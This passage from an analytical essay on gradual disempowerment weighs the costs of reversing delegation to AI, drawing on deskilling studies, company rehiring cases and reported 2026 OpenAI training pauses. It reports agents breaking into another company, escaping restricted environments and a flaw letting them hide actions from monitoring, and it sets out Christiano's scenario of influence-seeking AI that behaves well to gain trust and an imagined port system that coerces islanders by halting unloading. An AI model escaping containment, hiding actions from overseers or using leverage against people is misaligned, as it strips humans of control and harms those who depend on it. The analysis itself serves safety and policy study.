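Here *B* is the benefit the company expects from letting people decide again, *K* is the switching cost of restoring the old arrangement, and *C* is the competitive loss to rivals that keep delegating. AI resistance doesn't appear in the condition, so a reversal can be too expensive even if the software would never oppose it.

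When outsiders try to cheat the company's software in 2 percent of decisions, human approval costs $4 per order and prevents $7.50 in losses, so restoring it is worth $350,000 a year. In this example, the managers plan three years ahead, and approval slows the company enough to cost it $100,000 a year in deals lost to faster rivals. One year after the handover, the company can rehire a few of its old buyers for $200,000. After five years, it has to find and train new ones and rebuild its records, which costs $900,000.

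| When the company reverses | Benefit over three years | Switching cost | Competitive loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | $1,050,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | +$550,000 |
| After five years | $1,050,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 | −$150,000 |
| After five years, with less skilled buyers | $150,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 | −$1,050,000 |
| After five years, if rivals reverse too | $1,050,000 | $900,000 | $0 | +$150,000 |

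The figures are invented, but they show why lost skill matters so much. It raises the cost of switching, because new staff need training, and lowers the benefit. If the new buyers catch a quarter of the successful tricks instead of half, approval is worth only $50,000 a year.

Records can cause similar trouble if the software has kept its notes on 3,000 suppliers in a form that no person has ever had to read. A new buyer could ask another AI system to explain the notes, but would then have to trust its explanation. But AI that explains records well or trains new buyers quickly would lower the switching cost, so it doesn't have to rise every year.

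Managers have no reason to reverse a delegation if nobody notices the loss it causes. A company also has no reason to replace software that works well for it, even if the public would prefer people to make the decisions. Companies will therefore mostly reverse delegations that have failed commercially, but gradual disempowerment is mainly about the ones that succeed.

### How quickly people lose a skill

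The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen while they work. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors then examined some patients with AI and others without it. The team compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after.

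The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about one extra patient in seventeen.

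AI may not have caused all of the decline. Nobody assigned the before and after periods at random, and Zhou notes that the patients differed and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause, and its search found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

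A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

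| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unassisted work got worse. The lost skill might then return with practice once a doctor goes back to working alone, which would make delegation easier to reverse.

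The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Both studies concern assistance rather than delegation. The doctors held the camera throughout, whereas a buyer whose job has gone gets no practice. Airline pilots are in between, because they spend most of a flight watching an autopilot. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. If other work is similar, people who supervise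 software may lose the judgement they would need to take over in an emergency before they lose routine technique.

Lost skill can matter little as long as the AI keeps working. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not. A hospital could therefore accept some loss of unaided skill and still find more adenomas, but if it had to switch the system off, it would find fewer than it did before adopting AI.

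An organisation can also run out of skilled people even if its existing staff keep their skills. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, IBM found that hiring fewer beginners left it short of experienced staff several years later, and it is now recruiting more young employees. It can still do this because it has experienced people left to teach them.

### A loop in which delegation prevents its own reversal

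*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that lost skill and delegation reinforce each other until governments can't take back control. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. The paper is set in a future where AI selects the news and allocates much public money.

The loop starts when AI systems that compete for attention promote whatever causes outrage. Governments respond to one crisis after another, and human deliberation begins to look like a harmful delay, so they leave more decisions to AI. Analysts who could have studied slow dangers move to emergency work or resign. With fewer of them, the government is less able to question what the AI recommends, so it delegates still more. Once human ability falls below some threshold, rebuilding it would take years of funding, and the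 current crisis always seems a more urgent use of the money. Meanwhile, the AI keeps applying the values people gave it at the start, even if the public has changed its mind.

Sahoo modeled this with linked equations and ran simulations. Without countermeasures, human ability fell below the threshold within 15 to 20 years. With procedures for challenging AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important problems, it took 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on how fast Sahoo assumed that ability decays and were not measured in any government. Nobody knows where a real threshold would lie.

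A simpler example shows how much such assumptions matter. Suppose a ministry has 100 skilled analysts, needs at least 50 to check its AI, and loses 10 percent of them a year. If it trains nobody, it falls below 50 in the seventh year. Halving the rate of loss only delays this until the fourteenth. But if the ministry trains six new analysts every year, the number settles at 60, above the threshold. Sahoo's proposals include budgets protected during crises and important decisions that people must make themselves, and both could provide such steady renewal.

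Sahoo expects institutions not to pay to maintain skills they rarely need, because the money would always seem more useful elsewhere. But some institutions do pay. In the 2000s, the US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. The training was cheap to restore because other sailors had never stopped using the method. A government would find it much harder to recover a skill that every other government had also abandoned.

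### Companies that took work back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of about 700 customer service staff, and expected it to add $40 million to annual profit. According to *AI Layoffs Backfire*, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered service quality, and Klarna began hiring people again for difficult cases. Poor service had raised the benefit of going back to human staff, who were still easy to find.

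Klarna returned some conversations to people but didn't give up delegation. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* reports that Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,500 to 3,400 before it changed course. Later, in November 2026, the company announced an assistant that finds a product and buys it for the customer, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

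Workers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to fight for the reversal. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was reducing the number of calls. Workers said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. After several weeks the bank gave in, and it confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary (*CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*).

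It mattered a great deal in that dispute that the voice bot seemed to do its ordinary work badly, because the union could argue that the bank was harming itself. If the bot had answered every call well, the union would have had to make the bank give up a real saving, which is much harder. The bot's skill against opponents played no part in the dispute.

Ford discovered a similar mistake in its factories. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that over three years the carmaker hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers after automated quality checks fell short. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, put the benefit in warranty and recall costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company with that much to gain can afford a high switching cost. Ford could also still find engineers who knew how to look for faults, which may not be possible twenty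 years after an industry stops training them.

Surveys probably overstate how common such reversals are. SmarterArticles describes one by the recruitment-testing firm SHL, in which 16 percent of 2,036 employed Americans and Britons said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. That figure is hard to believe. The answers about the terms of a return are more useful, although they come from only about 330 people. Roughly half wanted a substantial pay rise and 8 percent refused to return, so employers pay more to get people back than they did to keep them.

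Careerminds, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, surveyed 600 personnel managers who had dealt with AI layoffs. *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* reports that 36 percent of their companies had refilled more than half of the jobs they had cut. But rehired workers may not regain the authority their jobs used to carry. If the purchasing company rehires a buyer to watch the software and handle complaints, purchases still go through without human approval.

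### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

AI laboratories have also taken back some of the freedom they gave their systems. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

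OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used teams of AI agents to search for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

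In late September OpenAI also said it had held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. By late November, OpenAI was again training its most advanced models and releasing new ones, under tighter restrictions.

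The company could do all this quickly because it owned the computers and its engineers still knew how to stop the work. OpenAI said the new safeguards had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is little for a company seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though the estimate excludes losses from the delay. The pauses were also short, so the company lost little to competitors.

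None of these reports describes an AI system trying to prevent a pause. Keeping agents inside a restricted environment is closer to a contest, because an agent that keeps trying new ways out is adapting to the defences. OpenAI made containment easier by cutting off the internet, just as the purchasing company could cap each order at $200 instead of making its software harder to fool.

It is less clear that OpenAI has fully regained control. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed its internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it relied on, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

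OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development whenever it can't make a system safe enough. OpenAI itself decides when that is true, and it loses more ground to competitors with every week it waits.

### Slowing down together

If all the leading companies slowed down at once, none would lose ground to the others. The idea gained support after the incidents of July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim.

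Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own promise to pause, committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators alone don't slow anyone down. The competitive loss disappears only if rivals agree to coordinate their pace. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

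Agreement is difficult even between two companies that both want to slow down. Suppose a three-month pause would save each of them $2 billion in accidents and cost each $500 million in delayed work. If both pause, each gains $1.5 billion. If only one pauses, it also loses $3 billion in business to the other, which leaves it $1.5 billion worse off and the other $3 billion better off. Each therefore has a reason to secretly break the agreement unless it expects the other to find out.

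Independent evaluators could help by telling each company whether the other was still training. Governments could make the pause compulsory. They may have to be involved anyway, since competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production.

To reach such an agreement, its supporters would have to overcome people who profit from staying outside it or who think a slowdown would let another country win, but nobody would have to beat an AI system. The competition had not eased by November. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said it would make sense to pace development, but described them as being in a "heated battle", with OpenAI's new model arriving days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

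### Whether a gradual loss leaves time to respond

Davidson, who doubts that aligned AI would disempower everyone, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears. They would have years to see what is going wrong and could use powerful AI to help correct it. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would all have an enormous incentive to act. A sudden seizure of power is harder to deal with because it may become obvious only when it is too late, and whoever is behind it will fight any response. He concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

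Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support him. The Commonwealth Bank changed course within weeks, and OpenAI stopped some of its training within about a month. But in both cases something had visibly gone wrong, and the organisation that had delegated stood to gain from stopping. Neither condition would hold if the software worked well while people slowly lost influence.

Extra time also helps only if people recognize the problem before reversal becomes too expensive. In the purchasing example, a company that reversed after one year gained $550,000, and one that waited until the fifth year lost $150,000. Managers who needed four years of losses to recognize the problem would then have no commercial reason to fix it. A shared incentive is not enough either, because each company pays for its own reversal while the benefit to human influence goes to the whole population.

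Christiano describes a worse possibility in Part II of *What failure looks like*, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence because doing so served them well in training. They behave well as long as good behaviour earns them more responsibility, and people come to depend on them. Eventually society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Christiano expects the disaster to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, the disruption puts others in situations they were never trained for, and those fail too. The influence-seeking systems then have little left to gain from behaving well.

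Large correlated failures have already happened without AI or any system with goals of its own. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. In 2017 malware disabled most of the computers at the shipping company Maersk. Staff took bookings manually while technicians reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The company's chairman said shipping volumes fell by only about 20 percent.

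Maersk recovered because its staff still knew how to do the work and other companies still had computers to sell. Neither would be available in Christiano's scenario. If a thousand companies use unrelated systems and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week, about ten fail and the other 990 can cover for them. If they all use the same model, there may be a 1 percent chance that they all fail at once, with nobody left to cover. We can't tell from past failures how likely this is, because no society has yet depended on AI to that extent.

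Such a failure could be permanent without any contest. If people no longer know how to run a power grid, a software fault can leave them without electricity until they learn, whether or not any AI wants that outcome. The strong reading is most convincing here, since people can fail to take control back even when nobody is trying to keep it from them.

If the AI obeys its owner and the owner wants to keep it, anyone who wants to reverse the delegation has to defeat the owner. The union did this at the Commonwealth Bank, and voters or legislators could do it on a larger scale. As in the fights over restricting delegation, the result doesn't depend on how good the AI is at beating opponents.

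Delegation still leads to a contest if the AI system tries to keep control against its owner's wishes. The longer people can manage without the system, the more adversarial skill it needs. Suppose software runs the only port on an island, and people would need six weeks to restart the port by hand. If the island has two weeks' worth of food, the software can stop unloading ships until the islanders give in, without having to outwit anyone. If the island has ten weeks' worth, the engineers have time to take over. The software would then have to keep them out while they tried one method after another, and it could lose the port if it were weak against human opponents.
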